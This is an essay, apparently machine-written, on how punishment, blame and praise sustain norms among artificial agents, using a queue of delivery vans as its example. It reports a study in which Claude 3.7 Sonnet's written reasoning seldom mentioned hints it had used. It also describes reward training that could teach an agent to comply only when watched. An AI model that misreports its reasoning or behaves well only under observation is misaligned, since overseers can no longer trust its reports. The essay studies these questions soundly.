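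Punishing can benefit the punisher in the long run. Suppose exactly four vans punish, and the other six leave on time only because of the penalties. If one of the four stopped punishing, it would save 0.009 parcels a day, but the six would start to overstay, and it would lose 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 parcels a day. An instrumental agent that understood this would go on punishing. With six punishers, however, any one of them could stop without causing other vans to overstay. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found a similar limit. Punishment can spread if the punisher's own share of the resulting benefits exceeds what it loses by punishing, but then only a modest part of the population punishes.

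### A small push from conformity

Henrich and Boyd proposed another way for punishers to survive. In their model, people learn partly by copying whoever is successful and partly by copying whatever is common, and the second tendency has a weight α between 0 and 1. Conformity could sustain cooperation without punishment only if α were above 0.5, but then no new practice could ever spread, however useful.

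Far less conformity is enough to preserve punishment once it is common. Let e be the chance that an agent makes a mistake, φ the cost of punishing and ρ the cost of being punished. Punishing remains common if α exceeds

eφ / (ρ(1−e) + 2eφ).

At the bay, e is 0.01, φ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. When choosing their software, companies would have to give only half a per cent of the weight to what most vans do.

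If even this were too much, agents could also punish those who failed to punish, and then those who failed to punish the non-punishers. Each further level is needed only if somebody makes another mistake, so the disadvantage of punishing at that level falls rapidly towards zero. At some level, even a slight tendency to conform outweighs it. Agents one level down then have a selfish reason to punish, because they would be punished if they didn't, and the same applies to each level below them. Henrich and Boyd thought endless levels of punishment were unrealistic, and their solution needs only a finite number.

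If the landlord enforced the norm, the vans would also not have to punish anyone themselves. But someone would have to pay the landlord, and Henrich and Boyd note that people in many small societies cooperate with little help from a state. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* examines what happens when agents may stay out of the shared project, as well as when groups compete. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation even if groups do not compete. The survival of punishers can therefore be explained, but each explanation depends on some further fact about how agents learn, meet or compete.

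### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated both first-order and second-order punishment in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He said that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often suffer punishment when others see them doing otherwise. This is narrower than Bicchieri's definition, which does not require punishment. His first simulation, the norms game, had twenty agents, each with repeated chances to break a norm. His second, the metanorms game, added punishment for agents that saw a breach and let it pass. The payoffs were:

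| Event | Effect on payoff |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks the norm | +3 for that agent, −1 for each of the others |
| An agent punishes a breach it has seen | −9 for the offender, −2 for the punisher |
| An agent punishes another for letting a breach pass (metanorms game only) | −9 for the lax agent, −2 for the punisher |

Each agent had two traits, which Axelrod called boldness and vengefulness. Before each opportunity to break the norm, the computer drew a random number S between 0 and 1, the chance that any given agent would see a breach. The agent broke the norm if its boldness was greater than S. An agent that saw a breach punished it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. A breach gained the agent 3 points, and each punishment took away 9. If all nineteen others were fully vengeful, the average total penalty would be 19 × 9 × S = 171S, so a breach would bring a net gain on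 average only if S was below about 2 per cent.

After four rounds, the most successful agents left two copies of themselves, the least successful left none, and the rest left one. The copies sometimes had small random changes to their traits. Axelrod ran the norms game five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that the norm would eventually collapse, with high boldness and low vengefulness, because agents that punished did worse than agents that did not. In the metanorms game, the norm became established in all five runs. Axelrod concluded that punishing agents that failed to punish defectors could prevent defection if conditions were favourable enough at the start.

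Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games with computing power that Axelrod did not have. They ran each one 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. Their results for the norms game bore out his conclusion, since the norm almost always collapsed. Those for the metanorms game did not:

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
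| Axelrod's own settings | It held in nearly all runs after 100 generations, but usually collapsed in the long run |
| Random changes to traits a tenth as frequent | It collapsed much sooner |
| Costs and penalties for punishing the lax cut to a tenth | It collapsed quickly |
| Agents picked in random pairs, with the more successful one copied | It collapsed quickly |
| Gain from breaking the norm raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost all runs |

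The norm tends to collapse because it works so well at first. When hardly anyone breaks it, vengefulness doesn't affect an agent's success, so the population's average vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. The few remaining breaches are also unlikely to be seen, so an agent that sees one and ignores it is unlikely to be caught, and it avoids the loss that comes with punishing. Punishment becomes rarer until boldness is an advantage again. A greater temptation to break the norm prevents this by causing enough breaches to keep agents punishing.

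Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. An agent could gain 3 from breaking the norm in a round, but could lose up to 171 for doing so and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought milder penalties for failing to punish were more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble as much at those who didn't complain about the lateness.

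Another assumption seems more important for artificial agents. In Axelrod's game, a single trait determines both how readily an agent punishes those who break the norm and how readily it punishes those who let them get away with it. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, since agents could then keep the norm but give up less to enforce it. A programmer could easily make one setting control both kinds of punishment in a van, but a rival could just as easily use separate settings, and its van would do slightly better.

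### Enforcing a useless rule

Boyd and Richerson studied what they called moralistic strategies, in which individuals follow a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If the penalties are large enough, such strategies can stabilise cooperation or almost any other costly behaviour once it is common, whether or not it benefits anyone.

A rule that every van must sound its horn for a full minute on arrival would reduce each van's deliveries by one parcel a day and help nobody. If all ten vans follow moralistic strategies with penalties of 0.2, a van that keeps quiet gains one parcel but loses 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 in penalties from the others. A van that sounds its horn but doesn't punish a silent neighbour saves 0.1 and loses 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 in penalties from the remaining vans. No van can gain by giving up the rule alone, even though all of them would be better off if they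 gave it up together.

This calculation does not include the benefit of the rule. Punishment can therefore explain why a norm persists without explaining why the group has that norm rather than another. Conformity does not select good norms either, since in Henrich and Boyd's model it protects whatever is already common.

Henrich and Boyd suggest that competition between groups selects which norms spread. Vans at a bay with the fifteen-minute rule gain two parcels a day, while vans at a bay with the horn rule lose one. Companies at the second bay might notice this and adopt the customs of the first. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested two implications of the idea that punishment evolved through such competition. They found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but punished cooperators about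 the same. This fits the theory, but it is indirect evidence about the past, and people might also punish defectors more in a contest simply because they want to win.

### Do people punish at their own expense?

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on this question in 2002. In it, 240 students played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing one unit cost the contributor 0.6 overall but brought the group 1.6. In half of the rounds, the students could then punish one another, paying one unit to take three from the target. The groups changed every round and no two students met twice, so a punisher could not benefit later if the target began to contribute more.

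Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over those without it. About three in five students contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while about two in five contributed everything they had in the last round with it.

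Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger drove the punishment. They asked the students how they would feel if they met someone who had contributed far less than the rest of the group, and nearly half rated their anger 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. These answers make the explanation plausible, but the students could have said they would be angry and still have paid to punish for another reason. The experiment also did not manipulate their anger, so it could not test how they would have behaved without it.

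Other experiments suggest that people punish violations of a norm, not just unequal results. Costa describes several that Gaus relied on, including one by Falk and colleagues that used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Falk and colleagues gave the proposer only two divisions to choose from. When the alternative to keeping 80 per cent was an even split, 44.4 per cent of responders refused the 80–20 offer. When the alternative was to give everything away, 8.9 per cent refused it. Accepting would have given responders the same 20 per cent in both cases, so they were evidently judging what the proposer could have done instead.

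In a later experiment by Falk and colleagues, three people played a prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In one version, each unit spent on punishment took one unit from the target, so a cooperator could not narrow the gap between itself and a defector by punishing. Even so, 59.6 per cent of cooperators punished defectors.

The punishers in these experiments had usually suffered from the behaviour they punished. *Do humans really punish altruistically* reports an experiment designed to remove features of earlier studies that might have produced punishment artificially. Victims of unfair treatment punished those responsible, but witnesses did not. If people generally behave like this, a norm will have many potential punishers when breaking it harms everyone a little, but may have only one when breaking it harms a single person. At the bay, an overstay harms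 all nine other vans, so there might be enough punishers, but there might not be if one van cheated another privately.

### Punishing the wrong people

Punishment can also undermine a norm. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities, who stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds. In rounds with punishment, students in Boston contributed an average of about 18 units out of 20, while students in Athens contributed fewer than 6. In some cities, students punished free riders only slightly more heavily than people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The researchers called the punishment of these contributors antisocial punishment and found more of it where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. Some of it may have been revenge by people who had been punished and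 guessed that the generous contributors were responsible.

A little antisocial punishment would be enough to make the arrangement at the bay fail. Suppose four vans that prefer to overstay each take 0.2 parcels a day from every van that leaves on time. A punctual van would then give up 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 parcels a day by keeping the rule. Even if all five of the remaining vans punished it for overstaying, they could take only 1.0 from it, so it would lose less by overstaying.

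Retaliation can discourage people from punishing. In a 2008 study, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back at those who had punished them, and they did so about a quarter of the time. Players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. In Fehr and Gächter's design, punished players had not been able to strike back.

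Retaliation is likely to matter most among people who know one another well. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that punishing a neighbour can damage a long relationship or provoke revenge against one's family. This may be why peer punishment seems to be more common in large societies, where people often deal with strangers. This is compatible with Binmore's point that small communities can watch their members with little effort, because a breach may be easy to see but dangerous to punish severely. Vans may have neither families nor long memories, but their owners could program them to retaliate, and other vans would then have to consider that risk before punishing.

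Even punishment that works uses up the resources of both the punisher and the punished. Anna Dreber and colleagues found in 2008 that the people who earned most in a repeated two-player game were those who punished least. *When Punishment Pays* argues that this is weak evidence about larger groups. Two players can already sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with a partner who doesn't, so a further penalty only wastes money. In a group, withholding cooperation hurts everybody, while a penalty can hurt the culprit alone. Also in 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of ten rounds with games of fifty. Over fifty rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, because contributions had risen and by then people seldom needed to punish. Over ten rounds, the costs of punishing were still too large for these groups to come out ahead. So a group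 recovers the early costs of punishment only if it stays together long enough.

### Are these Gaus's punishers?

Gaus used experiments like these to argue that real people are rule-following punishers. Costa thinks the evidence is too limited to show this. Most of the participants were university students, and when anthropologists took the ultimatum game to small societies in Asia, Africa and South America, the results varied widely. In some societies people rarely refused low offers, while in others they often refused offers of more than half. The more involved a society was in markets, the more its members behaved like the students. Costa grants that this partly helps Gaus, whose theory is about large market societies, but behaviour also varies among market societies.

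A more serious difficulty is that the players were usually anonymous, met once, and could not talk. Economists have good reason to exclude reputation, friendship and persuasion when they want to isolate one motive. But Gaus needs a conclusion about ordinary life, where all three are present and any of them might strengthen, weaken or replace that motive.

The economist Shmuel Zamir found that people's fairness may be less principled than it looks. He had people play repeated ultimatum games in which some opponents were computer programs. Some programs were fair, offering about half and refusing less. Others were tough, making low offers and accepting them. People adapted within ten rounds, even when only about 40 per cent of the players were programs. They made and accepted lower offers when the programs were tough. Zamir concluded that people make fair offers because those offers earn them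 the most, given what others will refuse.

This is a problem for Gaus if his punishers have to follow rules unconditionally, as Lister describes them. It is less of a problem for a theory like Bicchieri's, in which people follow a norm depending on what they expect of others. Someone who stopped refusing low offers once everyone made them might have been following a norm of fairness that no longer seemed to apply. Zamir's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the explanation that people learn which responses earn the most. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change which responses earn the most without changing what people expect of one another.

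Costa concludes that Gaus's account may still be right but needs support from outside these experiments. Gaus also drew on evolutionary psychology and on theories of how genes and culture evolve together, though Costa notes that these are controversial and partly conflict with each other. Much of this dispute does not matter for artificial agents. The experiments bear on whether humans are already disposed to punish, but the invasion argument requires only that enough members of a population are disposed to punish, and developers could give vans that disposition whether or not evolution gave it to people.

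### A disposition to punish

To play this part, a van must sometimes punish an offender even when letting it go would be better for the van, at least in the short run. The models represent this disposition as a number or a rule. In Axelrod's model, vengefulness is a probability. Henrich and Boyd's agents punish because they have copied others who punish, and the equations don't include how they feel about it. If the van in the queue holds up an overstayer because it is programmed to, the overstayer loses the same 0.2 parcels as it would if a furious human driver held it up.

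The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander considers this a failing of such models. Volkov reports that Alexander wanted "an account of why people really punish" and complained that the models only explain why people come to act as if they were punishing. Volkov replies that psychologists commonly define anger by what triggers it and what it inclines people to do, and that a model can include both. Alexander's complaint is a fair objection to anyone who offers these models as a full explanation of human morality, because people often want wrongdoers to suffer and feel satisfied when they do. But it does not show that a norm would be less stable among agents that lacked these feelings.

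Humans may still have come to meet the requirement through emotion, as Frank's example of the stolen briefcase suggests. A van could meet it with a rule that its owner could not switch off whenever enforcing the limit was inconvenient. Four vans with such a rule, if they were also certain to leave on time themselves, would be enough to deter the other six.

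## What blame and praise do that a penalty does not

An overstaying van loses 0.2 parcels when another van holds it up, whether or not anybody is angry. If blame only imposed losses like this, a list of penalties could replace it. But philosophers credit blame with several other effects, some of them on people other than the offender. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask which of these effects would remain if the offender were an artificial agent. They assume only that the agent has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them, as all ten vans do. They argue that if blaming such agents still does enough good, people have some reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

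### Giving wrongdoers what they deserve

Retributivists think it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer some harm. Blame can be such a harm, since most people dislike being blamed. Retribution may also support norms indirectly, because victims who expect an offender to suffer have less reason to take revenge themselves. Gogoshin (2021) notes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that some other primates share the human urge to retaliate, and that private revenge can start long cycles of violence.

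Altehenger and Menges doubt that retribution is valuable and also doubt that blame could achieve it against an artificial agent. In their view, to harm something is at least to cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. They think it plausible that current systems feel no pain, and see no general reason why blame would frustrate a system's desires.

A company could supply such a reason by giving its van the goal of a complaint-free record, which every complaint would set back. But a dispatcher who wanted the van punished for her missed slot would hardly feel that justice had been done because its complaint count had risen from three to four. The philosopher John Danaher calls this problem the retribution gap. People want to punish someone for a harm that a robot has caused, but may find nobody who deserves it.

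### Disapproval with nothing behind it

Blame can also change what the offender does next. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways this could work with a machine. Complaints could go to an engineer, who would decide whether they were justified and adjust the van's priorities. Or the van could learn from complaints directly, after training on a large collection of examples. They even see some advantages over people. Once the van had learned its lesson it would not give in to temptation, and a well-programmed van would not respond to criticism by blaming someone else. (It should still be able to blame the lorry that really did block the exit.)

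Penalties change behaviour, and Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) tested whether disapproval alone can too, in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. Students in Indiana and Lyon played a public-goods game like Fehr and Gächter's for thirty rounds, in groups of four, with 20 units each per round. In the first ten rounds they could only contribute. In the next ten, some groups could also pay to fine one another, while in other groups players could send each member between 0 and 10 points of disapproval, which cost the sender nothing and took nothing from the recipient. In the last ten rounds, they could again only contribute.

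Average contributions rose from 6.03 units to 11.14 in the groups that could impose fines, and from 6.55 to 8.97 in the groups that could only disapprove. The two methods worked about equally well for the first five rounds, and then fines worked better. But fines used up money, so the groups that could only disapprove earned more at first. The groups with fines later caught up but did not overtake them. When the researchers removed both options, contributions fell in every group.

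One person's disapproval seems to have had little effect. On average, players raised their contributions only after receiving more than 15 of a possible 30 points, which is more than any one member could send. With fines, a single point was enough. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval when they see that several others share it. Disapproval also had less effect when the groups changed every round. Contributions then averaged only 4.97 while it was available. So disapproval probably worked partly as a warning about later rounds, for example that the sender might stop contributing.

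A longer experiment gives more reason to think so. In 2012 and 2013, 224 students at the University of Guelph in Canada played forty rounds of a similar game. At first, contributions rose about as much in groups that could express disapproval as in groups that could fine. In the disapproval groups, contributions peaked in the seventh round and then declined, and by the last seven rounds they were no higher than in groups whose members could not respond to one another. Groups that could fine contributed about 33 units more per round, out of a possible 80. The researchers concluded that people learn to ignore disapproval that has no consequences. However, contributions were also high in groups whose members rated their disapproval without anyone else seeing it. This result is hard to explain, and the researchers suspected it was a fluke.

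An instrumental agent would treat disapproval from the start only as a sign that a penalty may follow. In the ten-van version of the bay, a van gains 0.7 parcels by overstaying. If complaints sometimes lead to penalties worth one parcel in total, the van should heed them only if it expects penalties to follow more than 70 per cent of its overstays. People seem to give disapproval more weight than this at first, perhaps because it usually has consequences in ordinary life, and to stop doing so when they find that it has none.

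### Reward and praise

Rewards also promote cooperation. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 estimates from earlier experiments. Rewards raised cooperation by about 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by about 0.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both worked better when they cost the giver something. Punishment also worked better when the same group stayed together. Masclet and colleagues mention an experiment by Martin Sefton, Robert Shupp and James Walker in which groups did best when they could use both rewards and punishments.

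Once every van leaves on time, however, the group seldom has to carry out a threatened penalty, but it has to give the promised rewards every day. To offset the 0.7 parcels that each of the ten vans could gain by overstaying, the group would have to hand over a total of seven parcels a day for as long as the norm lasted. If all ten vans both gave and received rewards, the transfers would cancel out. But each van would do better by collecting its own reward and not contributing to the others', so rewards have their own second-order free riders.

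Praise avoids this expense, but it seems to have the same weakness as bare disapproval. The economist Subhasish Dugar found in 2013 that approval raised contributions but did not keep them up. People also don't usually praise each other for meeting ordinary obligations. A dispatcher might thank a rival for giving up his slot to the insulin van, but if she thanked him every time his van left after fifteen minutes, he might wonder why she had expected it to overstay. Praise can therefore show which acts go beyond obligation. A bonus for each punctual departure does not show this, because it treats punctuality as a service to be bought.

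### Moral conversation

The philosopher Michael McKenna compares blame to a reply in a conversation. What someone does shows how he regards others. They respond by blaming him, and he can then offer an excuse, a justification or an apology. In Altehenger and Menges's example, you blame a friend for telling a mean joke about you. She learns how the joke struck you, and if she asks for forgiveness, the friendship may recover.

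Exchanges like this also help people work out what their norms are. Suppose a dispatcher complains about an overstay and her rival explains that his van was carrying insulin. They may then agree that medical deliveries should get twenty minutes. If he had simply received a forty-euro charge, they would have learned only that somebody had recorded an overstay.

In 2024, Altehenger and Menges thought it implausible that an AI system could take part in such a conversation. Often not even a system's designers could say why it had reached a decision, and Altehenger and Menges did not see how anyone could discuss the rights and wrongs of an action with an agent that could not explain why it acted. They wrote that ChatGPT, too, could not explain or justify how it came to its decisions, and that it was unclear whether it could ask for forgiveness or be forgiven.

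A delivery agent that runs on a current language model can understand the dispatcher's complaint, ask which slot she missed, and explain that a lorry was blocking the exit. It can also accept that the lorry was no excuse for the last ten minutes, and offer her its next slot. It can therefore hold its side of the conversation, and the doubt now is whether what it says about itself is true. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may describe their reasoning more accurately, but their fluency is not evidence that they do.

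People often explain themselves badly too. Gogoshin cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that they tend to invent justifications afterwards, so moral conversation can't require a perfectly accurate explanation. Whether the conversation has a lasting effect may matter more. Someone who has apologised will usually remember it the next day. A language model normally does not learn permanently from a conversation, so unless the system stores the complaint or the company retrains the model, the van may overstay again tomorrow and give the same apology.

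Altehenger and Menges also argue that blame can start a useful conversation even if the offender takes no part in it. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can no longer explain themselves or apologise, and doing so improves their own moral judgement. Dispatchers could likewise discuss a van that overstays. This would help them agree on a norm, but they would not learn whether the van had a good reason to stay, as they could by talking with it.

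### Protest and signals to others

Blame can also be a protest. According to the philosopher Angela Smith, people who blame are objecting that the victim did not deserve such treatment, and they want the wrongdoer or others to recognize this. Matthew Talbert adds that the protest is largely for the protesters and their fellow sufferers, so it makes sense even if it will never persuade the wrongdoer. Protest supports norms because silence can look like consent. If the dispatchers stopped objecting to overstays, a newcomer might reasonably conclude that the fifteen-minute limit had lapsed.

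In Altehenger and Menges's example, a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. They think pedestrians can protest against the car's priorities whether or not the car understands, just as people can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it. But the dictator can understand that he has treated people with contempt, and the car may not be able to. If nobody had chosen or tolerated the car's priorities, it would be less clear how the protest differed from shouting at a landslide. In practice, a company has usually chosen or tolerated them, and much of the protest makes sense because it is also aimed at the company.

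Shoemaker and Vargas, two philosophers of responsibility, think blame signals that the blamer cares about certain norms and is prepared to enforce them. If you angrily tell a colleague that his racist joke was unacceptable, the person he mocked learns that you are on her side, and everyone else in the room learns that you object to such jokes. The signal can work even if the offender isn't there. According to Shoemaker and Vargas, people blame wrongdoers face to face much less often than they blame them in other ways.

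Signals of this kind contribute directly to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, which depends on what people believe others think they should do. An invoice for forty euros shows what overstaying costs, but an indignant remark shows that the speaker thinks overstaying is wrong, and everyone who hears it can adjust their expectations. Altehenger and Menges argue that this works just as well when the offender is a machine. If a robot waiter served white customers first, other diners could object to show solidarity with those it had kept waiting.

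Blame is informative evidence of what people really think because it is often nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. This is a problem for anyone who recommends blaming machines because doing so is useful. If the dispatchers started expressing indignation at vans to strengthen the norm, their indignation would be weaker evidence of what they thought. Indignant messages from a van would be even weaker evidence, since its owner could program it to complain about every overstay except its own.

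### Changing the relationship

T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is, roughly, to judge that they have damaged their relationship with you or others, and to change your attitudes towards them accordingly. For example, you might stop confiding in a friend who has betrayed a secret. Blame need not involve anger or aim to punish. A relationship of this kind requires only that the parties can make decisions and conform to its standards regularly and not by accident.

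Altehenger and Menges think some AI systems meet this requirement. Their example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who considers it his duty to draw up the staff plan with great care. Suppose an AI system takes over his job and does it well for a long time, but then neglects the plan and searches the internet for bargains instead. Its users stop relying on it and order a replacement. They have changed the relationship because the system no longer has the priorities they could reasonably expect, much as donors might give less to a charity that had misused their money.

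The example works, but it makes blame hard to tell apart from ordinary caution. People also stop relying on a lift that keeps breaking down. At the bay, refusing to share slots with a van that often overstays is a form of partner choice, which purely instrumental agents already use. It may sustain the norm very well. But a friend who stops confiding in you because you betrayed her also thinks you owed her better. An agent can choose its partners without thinking that they owed it better.

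### Does blame mostly train people?

Gogoshin thinks philosophers overrate what blame does to the person who receives it. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him, which gives the man a reason to apologise. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if his friend had never found out and resented him. According to Gogoshin, the resentment makes breaking promises unpleasant for the man, so he is less likely to do it again, whether or not he comes to care more about promises. By blaming and praising each other, people are in effect "programming one another".

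People also judge each other mainly by behaviour, because they can't see motives. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and if a man behaves well only to impress onlookers, they encourage him by not blaming him. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise test for and develop only the ability to behave reliably as norms require. Strawson's followers look to these practices to find out what responsibility involves. If Gogoshin is right about the practices, a robot that reliably keeps moral rules is already responsible enough to belong to the moral community. It does not have to feel the sting of blame, because its design already makes it behave reliably, as the sting does for people.

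Gogoshin does not think such a robot would be morally autonomous, which would mean acting for moral reasons it recognised for itself. But blame does not reliably make people autonomous either, and may even hinder their autonomy by drawing their attention to the pain of being blamed.

The argument infers too quickly from what people can check what they are trying to find out. A mathematics teacher can't always tell whether a student has understood a proof or memorised it, but she is still testing for understanding. People also look beyond the outcome when they can. In Falk and colleagues' ultimatum game, responders were far more likely to refuse an 80–20 offer if the proposer could have offered an even split. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after a wrong, but considers their inquiries superficial and the answers they get unreliable.

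Gogoshin's standard also has the odd consequence that adults who consistently break moral norms are not responsible, because in Gogoshin's view they lack the capacity to keep those norms reliably. Calhoun (2024) argues instead, in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, that someone who keeps ignoring norms out of laziness or arrogance is still answerable for it. Calhoun's view is closer to how people blame. If a rival told his van to overstay every day out of contempt for the queue, the other dispatchers would blame him more as the weeks went by.

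### Is training by reward a form of blame?

If blame were mostly conditioning, training by reward might seem to be another form of blame. Gogoshin suggests that robots could use reinforcement learning to learn better behaviour from people's negative reactions. A complaint about an overstay would lower the van's score, and the training software would adjust the van to make overstaying less likely.

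This could teach the van to leave on time only when somebody is likely to complain. In the two-van game, overstaying brings 5 parcels and leaving brings 3 if the other van leaves on time. If a complaint takes 3 points off the score and the chance of a complaint is c, overstaying scores 5 − 3c on average, which is more than 3 whenever c is below two-thirds. The van would learn to leave on time on busy mornings and overstay on quiet evenings. Conditioning has the same limit in people, since others can respond only to what they see.

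This kind of training also lacks much of what blame contains. If a dispatcher says "You kept three of us waiting", the offender learns what he did wrong and to whom, and he can reply. A score of −3 doesn't specify what the van did wrong or whom it affected. Unless the designers have written an exception, a van stuck behind a lorry gets the same score as one that ignored the queue. A low score may not even be a penalty for the van, since the training software uses it to alter the van, which may have no goal of scoring well. Strawson would have called this the objective attitude, in which we treat something as an object to manage or train.

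Calhoun's own teaching is a closer comparison. If a student plagiarises, she fails him, because he knew the rule and could have kept it. If a student's essay has no clear thesis, she lowers the mark but doesn't usually blame him, because he is still learning how to write one. She holds both students to a standard. Most training by reward is like the lower mark, because it presupposes that the system can improve, but not that it should already have known better.

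Training can come closer to blame when it includes reasons and not just a score. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises its own draft answer using a written principle, then revises the draft. The developers then train the model on the revised answers. Still, the draft has usually wronged nobody, and no one resents the model for writing it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the term "machine guilt" for whatever internal state prompts a robot to correct its mistakes, but a robot could have such a state even if nobody blamed it.

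### The case against blaming robots

Babushkina (2020), in *Robots to Blame?*, argues that blaming robots is irrational because it does not meet the conditions that make blame, resentment, forgiveness and punishment rational. She also argues that it is morally wrong in itself, even if it has good effects. Part of her reasoning, as Gogoshin reports it, is that robots lack the psychology that holding someone accountable requires, because condemnation doesn't hurt them, they can't feel guilty, and nobody can forgive them. Blaming them therefore produces a "blame vacuum" and may turn the robot into a scapegoat for the people behind it.

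Others reach the first of these conclusions for different reasons. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that robots cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, puts AI systems among the agents that Strawson's followers exempt from blame, such as small children. He says that anger at a self-driving car that has hurt someone does not fit its target, though it may be natural to feel it. He adds that people don't necessarily stop feeling an emotion when they realise it doesn't fit.

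People do blame machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) trace blame to simpler judgements about what an agent knew and wanted and what its actions led to, which people can make about a machine without thinking that it feels anything. In other experiments, participants read about accidents involving machines. They blamed the machine more if the description called it an "autonomous robot", and this did not seem to be because they thought it had more feelings. If people blamed a van instead of its owner, a company would have good reason to emphasise how autonomous its vans were.

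Altehenger and Menges reply that blaming a person who isn't blameworthy is wrong mainly because it harms someone who doesn't deserve it, and blame does not seem to harm machines. This addresses unfairness to the robot, but not to the people who suffer when the real culprit escapes. They accept this second worry and say it may outweigh the reason to blame the robot. But sometimes nobody else is to blame, or the designer is far away while the victim is present and needs someone to take her side at once.

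None of this quite answers the charge of irrationality, because an attitude can be useful without being fitting. Believing that the bay's camera never fails might be useful, but that would not be evidence that the belief is true. Dispatchers could get most of the benefits without making this mistake by telling everyone that the overstay was unacceptable, supporting the driver who lost her slot, no longer sharing slots with the van, and directing their resentment at the company that set the van's priorities. This would leave a real gap only where no person or company was at fault.

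Gogoshin points out that such gaps also exist among people. Someone with an addiction or severe mental illness may be unable to give a victim the response she wants, and Gogoshin proposes institutions that would help make amends on the offender's behalf. Similar institutions could do the same for robots. At the bay, a fund that all ten companies pay into could compensate a dispatcher for her missed slot, though the compensation would not come with remorse.

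### Expecting people to comply

Calhoun thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what happens after someone breaks a norm. In a practice that works reasonably well, people believe that others should keep the basic rules and that they will. Passengers fall asleep on trains among strangers, and librarians don't follow readers around to make sure they don't tear pages out of books. Calhoun uses the term "compliance responsibility" for the disposition that justifies this trust. People mostly show that they recognise it in one another by not checking up, issuing reminders or demanding contracts.

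The disposition comes from learning how a practice works. Calhoun draws on Bicchieri's idea that people recognise a familiar type of situation and follow the behaviour that belongs to it without much thought. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students behaved at home as if they were lodgers, addressing their parents formally and speaking only when spoken to. Some relatives were angry, but many were bewildered and asked whether the student was ill. The parents had never needed a penalty to keep their children from addressing them so formally.

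On this view, surveillance and penalties are substitutes for compliance responsibility. If the drivers at a bay leave on time only because of the camera, the landlord has their compliance but can't trust them. Blame also depends on trust, because it can elicit guilt and an apology only from someone who already cares about the norm to some extent. Someone who doesn't care will hear only a threat, and someone who has never heard of the norm needs an explanation first. When an eleventh van arrives from another city and stays for half an hour, the sensible response is to tell it about the limit.

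Calhoun's account can partly accommodate artificial agents, because she thinks much of what supports a norm is habitual compliance that involves no resentment. A van that understood the practice and left on time every day would give the dispatchers little reason to blame it. But Calhoun does not think compliance responsibility can rest on fear of sanctions alone, so the van that leaves solely to avoid the fine would not be responsible in this sense.

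It would also be risky to trust vans by default as we trust people. People trust strangers on trains because they have long experience of how passengers behave, and because one passenger being a thief does not mean the rest are. But an overnight update might make every van running the same software start overstaying the next morning, and dispatchers who had long since stopped checking the log would be slow to find out why the queue had grown.

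## Whether norms could survive without resentment and guilt

The passengers in Calhoun's example, asleep on a train among strangers, resent nobody, but most would resent a thief if they woke to find their bags gone. Strawson and Gaus both thought human society depends on this readiness to resent. Some critics reply that people could live without it, and might even live better. Nobody has observed a society without resentment and guilt. The closest evidence comes from people who feel unusually little guilt, but they live among others who feel it normally.

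### Strawson on why people cannot stop

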